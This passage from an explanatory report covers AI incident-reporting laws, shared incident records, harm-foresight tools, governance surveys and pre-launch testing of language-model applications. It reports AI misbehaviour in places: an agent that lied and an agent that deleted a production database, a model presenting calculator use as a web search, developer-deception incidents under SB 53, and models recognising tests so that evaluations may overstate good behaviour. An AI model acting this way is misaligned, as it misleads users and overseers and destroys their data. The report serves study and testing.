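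The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty is in Article 73, in the ninth chapter, and the data policy think tank FPF (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change. The duty therefore formally began in August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so the duty probably has little practical effect until December 2027. The Commission had not published its final guidance by July 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

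The duty to report serious incidents has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the amending law did not delay it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report. According to Orrick, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, will receive reports about high-risk systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

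California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The threshold is broadly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event.
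- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These duties don't apply to most application teams. The online shop's refund assistant is not a high-risk system. Acme's system isn't either, because the Act's entry on insurance pricing covers only life and health insurance. A company that sells software for screening job applicants would be covered once the high-risk rules apply. Neither law would have required a report of the PocketOS deletion, which injured nobody and happened in software for car rental firms. Laws on data breaches can still apply to such losses.

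Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The students in Almendralejo had used an app of this kind on their classmates three years earlier. Orrick explains that the ban covers general systems as well as purpose-built ones, if such images are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A team offering an image generator in the EU therefore has a legal duty to foresee this failure and guard against it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

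### Liability for what a chatbot tells a customer

Courts can also change companies' behaviour by making them pay, but they have decided few cases about chatbots' statements, and Moffatt's is still the best known. PYMNTS's headline *Courts to Companies: You Own What Your Chatbot Says* (2026) goes further than that ruling, which came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts.

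A court in Georgia reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that its answers could be wrong and partly because Walters had suffered no loss.

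The two cases involved different law and different relationships. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, relied on the answer and lost money, whereas the journalist asked a general chatbot about a stranger and checked the answer. An application team whose chatbot explains the company's own prices or policies is closer to Air Canada's position, and a general warning about mistakes may not protect it.

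People who use a general chatbot in their work may themselves be held responsible for its errors. Popchanovska and colleagues describe *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief with non-existent cases that ChatGPT had generated. The ruling was widely publicised, yet courts have continued to penalise lawyers for the same mistake. Publicity and the threat of a fine may have made it less common than it would otherwise be, but they have not eliminated it.

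### Do shared records prevent repeated failures?

Supporters of shared incident records hope to follow aviation, where reports of close calls lead to repairs before anyone dies. Kumar and colleagues say they built their registry to prevent repeated agent failures. A team can look up how an agent failed elsewhere, recreate the conditions and test its own product before its customers run into the same failure.

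Sceptics can reply that incident records lead teams to prepare for the last newsworthy failure. The Replit entry illustrates this risk, because an agent that lies makes a better story than a lack of separation between two databases. A team that responds to the headlines may add a test for false reports but overlook a token in a stray file. The next accident then has a different cause but the same result, as happened at PocketOS.

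OWASP's 2026 data provides some evidence for each view. Practitioners' fears about misinformation differed widely from the recorded incidents, as one would expect if teams concentrate on dramatic attacks. But the incident records also revealed this gap, and OWASP moved misinformation up its list as a result. A large collection of incidents can correct the impression left by a few famous cases, as long as its editors remember that it too contains only what someone chose to record.

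Shared incident records are most likely to prevent repeat failures when they reach a company whose product many others depend on, such as a model provider, a hosting company or the maker of a popular coding agent. When Railway delayed deletions, it protected every customer who used that command, including those who had never heard of PocketOS. A new checklist entry protects only the teams that read it, recognise that it applies to their product and act on it.

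An application team without that reach can still learn from an incident by recording its mechanism. An online shop may see little relevance in a report that an agent deleted a car rental company's data. It has more reason to check its refund function if the report explains that a program found a credential with more power than its task needed, and that the receiving system carried out an irreversible command at once. Larry Maccherone, a software entrepreneur quoted by ReversingLabs, doubts that even good controls can keep up, because an agent's behaviour is never quite the same twice. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and finding their causes. That would shorten the next failure, but a deletion that takes nine seconds leaves so little time to respond that detection is a poor substitute for prevention.

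To show that a failure mode recurs less often after a change, researchers would need to define it in advance and count it before and after the change, using the same detection method and recording how many opportunities it had to occur. They would also need a comparison group, because newer models or more cautious users could produce the same improvement. Railway's delay would make a good test. Researchers could compare mistaken deletions per 10,000 commands, and the share that ended in permanent loss, before and after 1 May 2026, then look for the same trend at a hosting company that had made no change.

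Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for applications built on language models. Popchanovska and colleagues leave the effectiveness of responses to future work, and the Agent Incident Registry has no exposure figures. The closest evidence is the fall in timeouts for one customer of Microsoft's model service, but Microsoft's staff used the company's own logs to find and fix that fault, without any shared record.

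Compulsory reporting will not provide the missing data on recurrence soon. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. Those incidents should be too rare for year-to-year changes to mean much, and the summary will not cover wrong refunds or deleted bookings. Companies such as Railway and Replit can measure recurrence better, because they can count both the accidents on their platforms and the commands that could have caused them.

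## How well teams foresee failures and how many prepare for them

Incident records help an application team only if someone works out before launch how they apply to the product. The most direct way to measure this foresight is to compare a team's list of expected failures with the failures that occur. When Shebl and colleagues did this in a hospital, 13 of 22 reported incidents were of a type that two teams had listed. Much of the evidence on AI is less direct and comes from warnings that developers publish, experiments in which people name possible harms, and surveys of how companies have prepared.

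### What model developers warn about

A model card describes a model and, ideally, its risks. Developers publish these cards on Hugging Face, where others can download the models and build on them. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 for warnings.

Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the site's template unfilled. Many others were copies, and removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards with unique risk text, about 0.6% of the total. The share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in October 2022. The researchers suspect that many newer models are adaptations of older ones and reuse their text. A copied warning may still be correct, but it doesn't show that anyone considered the new model's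 purpose.

The researchers extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the 2,672 cards. They used GPT-4o to sort these risks, along with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, into seven categories. Its labels matched a human's on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and the researchers then checked the developers' risks by hand.

| Category | Share of risks named by developers | Share of recorded incidents |
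|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures of capability or safety | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Misuse, such as fraud | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers have a blind spot for misuse. Academic and industry researchers came closer to anticipating it. Misuse made up 17% of the 967 risks that MIT compiled from 43 published frameworks. But researchers wrote even less than developers about misinformation (6%) and far more about economic, social and environmental harm (18%). Rao and colleagues defend the emphasis on economic, social and environmental harm because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news as a single event.

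The two columns of percentages can differ for reasons other than poor foresight. Each column adds up to 100%, so a developer who lists ten kinds of bias and one kind of fraud lowers the share for misuse despite having foreseen both. The incident column depends on what journalists cover, and they are more likely to cover a scam that uses a faked video than a classifier that does badly on long texts. The columns also describe different systems. Most of the models on Hugging Face process language, while the incidents include one in which a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray.

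It is also unclear whether the developers' column counts duplicates. The researchers write that they compared all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including duplicates, but they report the same 44% and 37% for the distinct risks. If the column does count duplicates, a few widely copied paragraphs could greatly affect the result.

The main limitation for an application team is that model developers write the model cards and often cannot know what others will use a model for. A developer can warn that a model handles only texts of up to 128 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. But only the online shop knows that its assistant will be able to issue refunds and could therefore predict that a forum of bargain hunters would take an interest. The catalogue provides little evidence about how well application teams foresee failures, but it shows how little help they can expect from the documents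 that come with a freely available model.

The wording of the warnings is often a bigger problem than their subject. On some cards, the only warning is that a model "makes mistakes". Another card's warning, that a video model "outputs realistic faces", could cover many different harms, so readers can't tell which to prevent. In one recorded incident, scammers used faked videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues recommend that every description of a risk at least state the situation in which harm could occur. "The assistant may make mistakes" is too vague for the shop's team to test, but they could write a test for "the assistant refunds an order that phone staff refunded this morning".

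### Experiments with the premortem

Teams may be able to foresee more failures by holding a premortem, in which they imagine that their project has already failed. Much of the method's reputation comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether each event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave longer explanations, with more specific reasons, when they believed the event was certain. Placing it in the past made little difference on its own. This suggests that the leader of the shop's premortem should say as a fact that the assistant failed, rather than ask what might go wrong.

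Klein, who popularised the premortem, overstated the finding when he later wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The experiment examined the reasons people gave but did not test whether they were correct.

In 2010, Klein tested the premortem with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. They asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods of criticism, such as listing pros and cons. That is useful for an overconfident team, but a team can lose confidence in a plan without identifying the failure that will actually happen. Klein also invented the premortem, so he was not the most neutral person to test it.

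A premortem takes so little effort that the shop can justify holding one without strong evidence that it works, but the shop would need better evidence to treat a premortem that found few problems as a sign that the product was safe.

### A tool that suggests harms

Farsight, a tool that researchers at Google built in 2023 and 2024, gives people material to react to so they don't have to start from scratch. It runs alongside the screen where someone writes instructions for a language model, compares the instructions with articles in the AI Incident Database and displays the closest matches. It also uses a language model to list possible uses of the product, the people each use might affect and the harms they might suffer. In the full version, users can explore and extend these lists as a branching diagram.

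Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote instructions for language models at work. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about potential harms while writing, and none of the six without it did. Ten people at one company are too few for a reliable percentage, but their answers suggest that foresight is often missing because nobody has asked for it. One participant in the later experiment said that developers had few incentives to think about harms, and several participants had never tried to do so before.

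The experiment had 42 participants, also from Google, and three main steps:

1. Each person spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause, without any help.
2. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a tool for detecting toxic text. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version and 14 used a written guide, which combined a Microsoft procedure with a list of 20 types of harm.
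3. Finally, they had ten minutes to list harms from an article summariser, again without help.

People who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in the last step than in the first. Those who had used the simpler version named 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide named 0.14 fewer. The researchers tested each group's change against zero rather than against the other groups. They attribute the guide's poor result to the effort it required. Three people named noticeably fewer harms after using it, perhaps because they were tired.

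Longer lists help only if the extra harms are worth knowing about. Seven specialists, including four of the paper's authors, rated the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms participants had collected, without knowing which tool each harm came from. Average ratings did not change significantly in any group, and Wang and colleagues take this to mean the quality of the lists stayed the same.

The ratings are too inconsistent to support that conclusion. The raters all had experience with responsible AI and looked at the same descriptions, but their agreement on the harms was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. With so much noise, the quality of the lists could have risen or fallen without the experiment detecting it.

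The change in participants' reasoning may matter more than the number of harms. At first, most asked how the feature could go wrong, for example by producing a false summary. This is how failure mode and effects analysis works. Afterwards, more began by asking who would use the feature and for what. All three aids encouraged this shift, Farsight most strongly.

For instance, the software generated a scenario in which a human resources department used the toxicity detector to screen job applicants. One participant reasoned that the detector would probably misjudge some under-represented groups more often, and that this would hurt the company's efforts to hire a diverse workforce. Such harm could occur even if the developer found no fault when examining the detector alone. Participants said that imagining such uses was the hardest part of the task. One realised that their first list assumed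 an American setting and left out governments that might monitor people's phones.

It is unclear how much the incident articles contributed, because everyone who saw them also saw harms written by a language model. Participants rated the panel of articles lower than Farsight's other features. Some found the incidents irrelevant, and some did not want to stop and read. When the panel showed a report about bias in software that detects emotion in text, a few people immediately saw that a toxicity detector could have the same problem, while others overlooked it.

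The last step came minutes after the second, so the experiment cannot show whether the habit lasts. The researchers also did not follow real products to see whether people who had used Farsight prevented more failures. But after seeing the longer list of harms, one participant said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building.

Farsight is now mainly of historical interest as software, because language models have improved greatly since 2024 and a team can ask one for a hundred possible failures. Deciding which of those failures are worth testing is harder than listing them.

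Later tools try to base their suggestions more closely on evidence. RiskRAG, which Rao worked on with another team and which was released in 2025, helps developers write the risk section of a model card by drawing on other models' cards and reports in the AI Incident Database. Rao and colleagues recommend this approach over relying on a language model's ideas alone. Evidence of past harm makes a suggestion easier to defend in a meeting, but it also steers a team towards failures that the news has already covered.

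Researchers could test whether any of these tools helps by giving them to half of a group of application teams and counting the failures each half fixed before launch and encountered afterwards. With those counts, the number of harms on a list would matter much less.

### What companies say about their preparations

Surveys cover far more organisations than experiments can, but most of the sponsors have something to sell. BSI, the UK's national standards body, certifies companies to an international standard for managing AI and runs courses on it. ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, offers training and credentials. IBM sells AI governance software. Their figures may well be accurate, but each sponsor has a reason to ask questions that reveal a gap and to describe the gap in alarming terms.

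The word "sleepwalking", for instance, comes from the title of BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025). BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) gave updated figures for some of the same topics. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* reported early results from its 2026 poll. Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026) reported on a poll that IBM commissioned. The UK government has no such commercial interest in its survey of cyber breaches, which ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, summarises in *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*.

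| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| BSI, August 2025 | More than 850 business leaders in seven countries | 30% had a formal process for assessing where AI might create new vulnerabilities. 29% had a process for managing AI incidents. 24% had an AI governance programme. |
| BSI, 2026 | Apparently 1,287 business leaders in nine markets | 38% had an AI governance programme. 75% had experienced an AI failure in the past year. |
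| ISACA, February 2026 | 681 professionals in Europe, in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy | 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. 21% said within half an hour. |
| IBM, September 2026, reported by Nordqvist | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | About 80% said an AI incident had reached the board or senior leaders in the past year. Of these, 40% had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. |
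| UK cyber breaches survey, 2026, reported by ICAEW | Businesses and charities that were using, adopting or considering AI | About 25% had security practices for managing AI risks. |

None of these surveys separates teams that build products on language models from other organisations that use AI. A company whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails counts the same as one whose chatbot can issue refunds. Their questions also cover whole organisations, so a bank with a risk assessment for only one of its twenty AI systems could truthfully answer yes.

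BSI's 30% refers to a formal process, so a small team that held a premortem and wrote release conditions on a whiteboard might answer no, while a large company with an unread policy would answer yes. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) reports that 34% of organisations with at least 250 staff had an AI governance programme in 2025, compared with 16% of smaller ones.

That document also reports that 28% of the 3,000 companies covered by the AI Company Data Initiative conduct AI impact assessments, close to BSI's 30% for risk assessments. Only 12% had policies for human oversight of AI systems, while 40% of respondents in ISACA's poll said that humans approve most AI-generated actions in advance. The two samples differ, which may explain the gap, but it may also be that people often check an AI system's work without a policy requiring it. Such checks can disappear unnoticed when the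 person who does them leaves or becomes busy.

### Are companies becoming better prepared?

The share of business leaders who report an AI governance programme rose from 24% to 38% in a year, according to BSI. Part of this increase is probably real, since more companies now depend on AI. But the 2026 poll covered nine markets instead of seven countries, and comparisons between BSI's earlier polls were also unstable. Between February and August 2025, the share of leaders who said that formal processes controlled AI use rose from 15% to 47%. Over the same period, the share whose organisations included AI risks in their wider compliance work fell from 60% to 49%. It seems unlikely that companies would triple one kind of control while cutting back on another, so a change in who answered is a likelier explanation for at least part of the movement.

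The trend in incident planning is even less certain. In *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, Mills (2026) writes that 47% of businesses in BSI's October 2026 poll had a formal process for managing AI incidents, which would be a large rise from 29%. However, 47% is also BSI's 2025 figure for formal control of AI use, so Mills may have confused the two results. Mills also gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's duties for high-risk systems, although the EU had postponed them.

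BSI also reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year, but this figure depends on what respondents consider a failure, which could range from a bad summary to a leak of customer data. The figure also doesn't show that governance programmes fail to prevent harm. Companies with a programme may use AI more and be better at noticing mistakes, so they would report more failures even if each use were safer. BSI acknowledges that there is little evidence that any one way of organising AI governance is best at preventing failures.

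The IBM poll comes closer to measuring whether companies learn from incidents. Nordqvist presents the 40% who changed their governance policy as a sign that oversight is lagging, but a policy change is not always the right response. Railway changed its product to delay deletions by 48 hours, and an executive there could still have answered no to IBM's question. Some of the other 60% may have made similar repairs and some may have done nothing, but the poll does not distinguish between them. Executives at large organisations also may not know which repairs their engineers have made.

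Poor preparation is common outside AI too. In the UK survey, only about 30% of businesses and charities had done any cyber security risk assessment, and 25% of businesses and 19% of charities had a formal incident response plan. A company that has never planned for an ordinary security breach is unlikely to have planned for chatbot failures. Basic measures, such as a named person to call and a tested backup, would help such companies with both.

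### Who knows how to switch it off?

ISACA asked how quickly an organisation could stop an AI system during a security incident. This is the most useful question in these surveys, because it concerns something a team will need to do in an emergency. ISACA concluded from the answers that, at most organisations, a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour.

The answers do not fully support this, because the 59% said they did not know how long it would take, which does not mean it would take a long time. Many respondents work in audit or privacy and would not do it themselves, while an engineer in the same organization might be able to do it in a minute. Excluding the "don't know" answers, about half of respondents chose half an hour or less.

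Still, auditors and security staff ought to have seen a record of any shutdown test, so their uncertainty suggests that many organisations have never run one or have not written down the result. A fifth of respondents also did not know who would ultimately be accountable if an AI system caused harm, and only 42% were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on this poll, *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026), although the poll describes no particular failure.

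Half an hour would also be far too slow for the shop's refunds or for PocketOS's database. The shop should test its off switch without warning the developer on call, and measure the time until a test refund fails.

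## Testing before launch and checking the forecast afterwards

A team that foresees a failure still has to find out whether its product fails that way, and how often. Testing before launch is a good way to show that a failure can happen, but it shows how often only if the test conversations resemble the ones customers will have. The team cannot be sure they do until it has measured the same failures after launch.

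### Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) explains how to test a whole application rather than only the model inside it. IMDA is the Singapore government agency responsible for the digital industries. The kit's guidelines are voluntary and draw on tests of real products by more than 30 companies. They cover five risks, which the table applies to the online shop's refund assistant.

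| Risk | Example at the shop | Test of the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Gives the wrong returns deadline | Compare answers with expected ones; ask about unrelated subjects and see whether it declines | Document search |
| Bias in decision making | Grants more exceptions to customers with certain names | Compare results between groups; change only the name and ask again | Model, instructions, input filters |
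| Undesirable content | Insults a customer | Measure how often and how easily testers can produce such text; check that harmless questions still get answers | Filters, instructions |
| Data leakage | Reveals another customer's address | The same, with private data | Filters, instructions |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Obeys an instruction hidden in pasted text | Attack it directly and through material that it reads | Filters, instructions |

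In output testing, the team judges only the product's output, not how the product works. It might ask 100 questions about returns and compare each answer with one the returns manager wrote. Long answers are easier to mark if the team splits them into separate claims. A claim such as "You can return the blender within 30 days" may be accurate but incomplete if the customer also has to pay the postage.

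A second language model usually marks the answers, because reading thousands of them by hand would take too long. IMDA advises having experts check a sample of the marks, because the marker can make the same mistakes as the product. A faulty marker sometimes also gives a very low score to a product that works well.

In component testing, the team examines the product's parts to find out why it failed. IMDA compares document search to an open-book exam, in which a student can fail by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. The shop would fix its search in the first case and its instructions to the model in the second. The team can test a part on its own, or remove it and see what changes.

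Component tests are also useful when every answer is right. The assistant might fetch an irrelevant page and still say "30 days" because many shops have that rule. It would then give the wrong answer as soon as the shop changed its policy.

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 test questions for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a broad one. A fixed set works well for failures the team already knows about. To find others, IMDA recommends red teaming, in which people or programs probe the product freely and adapt to its replies. Public attack suites are only a start. When the testing company Advai examined CheckMate, a fact-checking service on WhatsApp, it used several hundred prompts from public suites and 386 that people wrote for the service. The tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

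The Starter Kit covers applications that produce text and leaves agents to later editions. Its five risks do not include missed hand-overs to staff or silent technical faults. The shop would therefore need its own tests for both, and for whether the refund function pays the right person exactly once.

### What score is good enough?

IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a mistake in a poem matters less than one in a medical diagnosis. It tells each team to choose its thresholds before testing, so that the results don't influence the choice. A team that changes a threshold later should record the evidence for doing so.

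For severe or illegal outcomes, IMDA recommends a threshold of zero failures in the test set. For other outcomes, a team can compare the product with the staff who did the job before, a competing product, the underlying model or its own previous version. The shop might set a threshold of zero for payments to the wrong card and require answers about returns to be at least as accurate as those of its phone staff.

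Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. A chatbot that answered each prompt once could therefore pass with 80 unsafe responses. One of those could tell a citizen to stop taking essential medicine, so any failure on a high-stakes subject requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

One answer per question is also not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. The researchers collected 20 answers to each prompt under varying random settings and took the majority verdict as correct. A single answer matched that verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95% of the time.

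A majority vote is a lenient standard for a safety test. A prompt that produced a harmful answer four times out of 20 would count as safe, even though one customer in five would receive it. The shop should count every wrong refund in its repeated tests rather than go by the majority.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the shop runs 300 test conversations and the assistant handles them all correctly. If the true failure rate is p, each conversation has a probability of 1 − p of going well. The probability that n independent conversations all go well is

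(1 − p)ⁿ

The team wants to rule out any failure rate so high that a clean result would have been unlikely. The usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 test conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out 1%, which would mean 200 failures in a day of 20,000 conversations.

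| Clean test conversations | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 20,000 conversations | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1,200 | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 | Almost none |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that test sets of ordinary size provide good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. A model that fails once in 100 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. For a model that fails once in 1,000, the chance is 59%.

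The number of tests needed to detect rare failures is easy to underestimate. By the formula above, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A footnote in the Starter Kit suggests that about 10,000 are enough, but that many prompts have only a 63% chance of including such a failure.

Drug companies use the rule of three when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age. If 30 of the shop's 300 conversations concerned recalled products, the upper limit on the failure rate for those conversations is about 10%, compared with 1% for all 300.

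The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the team wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, the results within a scenario will tend to go together, and 300 prompts will contain less information than they seem to. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 prompts are then worth about 158 independent ones, which raises the upper limit to roughly 1.9%, or 380 failures a day. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for formal reports. A red-team tester who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100.

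The most important assumption is that the test conversations represent real ones. Suppose a tenth of customers ask about a recalled kettle, the assistant always gets this wrong, and the test set has no questions about kettles. All 300 tests will pass, and the assistant will fail 2,000 customers a day. Adding more tests with the same kind of question would not reveal the problem.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. Prompts in the two sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is to be expected because most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. The sets may still resemble real attacks, but even a perfect score on them does not measure how often a chatbot will fail ordinary users.

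A clean result is also worthless if the test could not have caught the failure. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the test on a system known to have the fault. The shop could put last year's returns policy back into the document store and check that its tests fail.

### Why hard cases do not give a failure rate

Many teams build their tests from conversations that an earlier version got wrong. These tests are valuable for checking repairs, but their failure rate does not measure how many customers will have a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that this limitation applies to its own set of hard prompts, which OpenAI built from real conversations that its existing models handled badly.

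*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, shows how misleading the hard prompts would be as an estimate. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

| Type of disallowed content | Hard prompts failed | Replies that failed in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.11% | About 60 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | About 330 |
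| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | About 1,200 |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.0046% | None |

The ratio varies too much for a team to divide its hard-prompt score by a fixed number and get a realistic rate. The real rate can also change without any change in the hard-prompt score. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed any of the hard prompts on extremism, but the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between the two models.

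### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast real failure rates by showing a new model the conversations that people had with the old one. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Choose random points in recent conversations at which the user has just sent a message. Keep the conversation up to that point and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
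3. Use software to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model count each known kind. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and applications that other companies had built on its models. The results therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use better than they describe a product like the shop's.

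For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tools. They filed forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation afterwards and filed new ones. They first looked at the real outcomes the day after filing the new forecasts. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not entirely before launch. The tests on earlier releases were retrospective.

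#### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Researchers could compare it with the hard prompts in 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither model had failed on any prompt. With smaller changes included, the gap narrowed, and the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

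Forecasting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories than the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will behave like the last one. But the data provided no evidence that it was more accurate on average (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer in eight.

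Simulation also came closer to the real rate than the hard prompts did in six of the nine categories where both gave an estimate. The researchers had converted hard-prompt scores into rates by fitting a separate curve to the three earlier models for each category. For help with non-violent crime, the hard prompts gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies and simulation gave 12.0. The real rate was 11.4. Simulation's overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

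The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of such errors by simulating GPT-5.4 with its own conversations and comparing the result with its real behaviour. The model and the users were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. They concluded that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live service. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a set-up more easily than they can predict how users will change.

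OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15. This is accurate enough to decide which problem to work on first, but a team that used it to approve a launch would have to accept an occasional error like the one for calculator hacking.

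The automated search would also have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1. This was the only important new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the study, and it was fairly common. The result shows that the search can work, but it doesn't show how often the search would miss a problem.

#### Models can recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would with customers. To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. The main signs of a test were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file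 called "solution.py".

These figures show that a model can easily recognise the tests when asked to, but GPT-5.2 may not have changed its behaviour each time. In alignment tests, which examine whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2–26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo Research found little misbehaviour in its tests of the recently launched GPT-6 Astra. Apollo considered this weak evidence of good behaviour because the model recognised tests more often than before.

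An application team can remove the easiest clues that a conversation is a test. The shop's testers should use realistic names, order numbers and spelling mistakes instead of having "Test Customer 1" request a refund for "Item A".

#### Rare failures and tools

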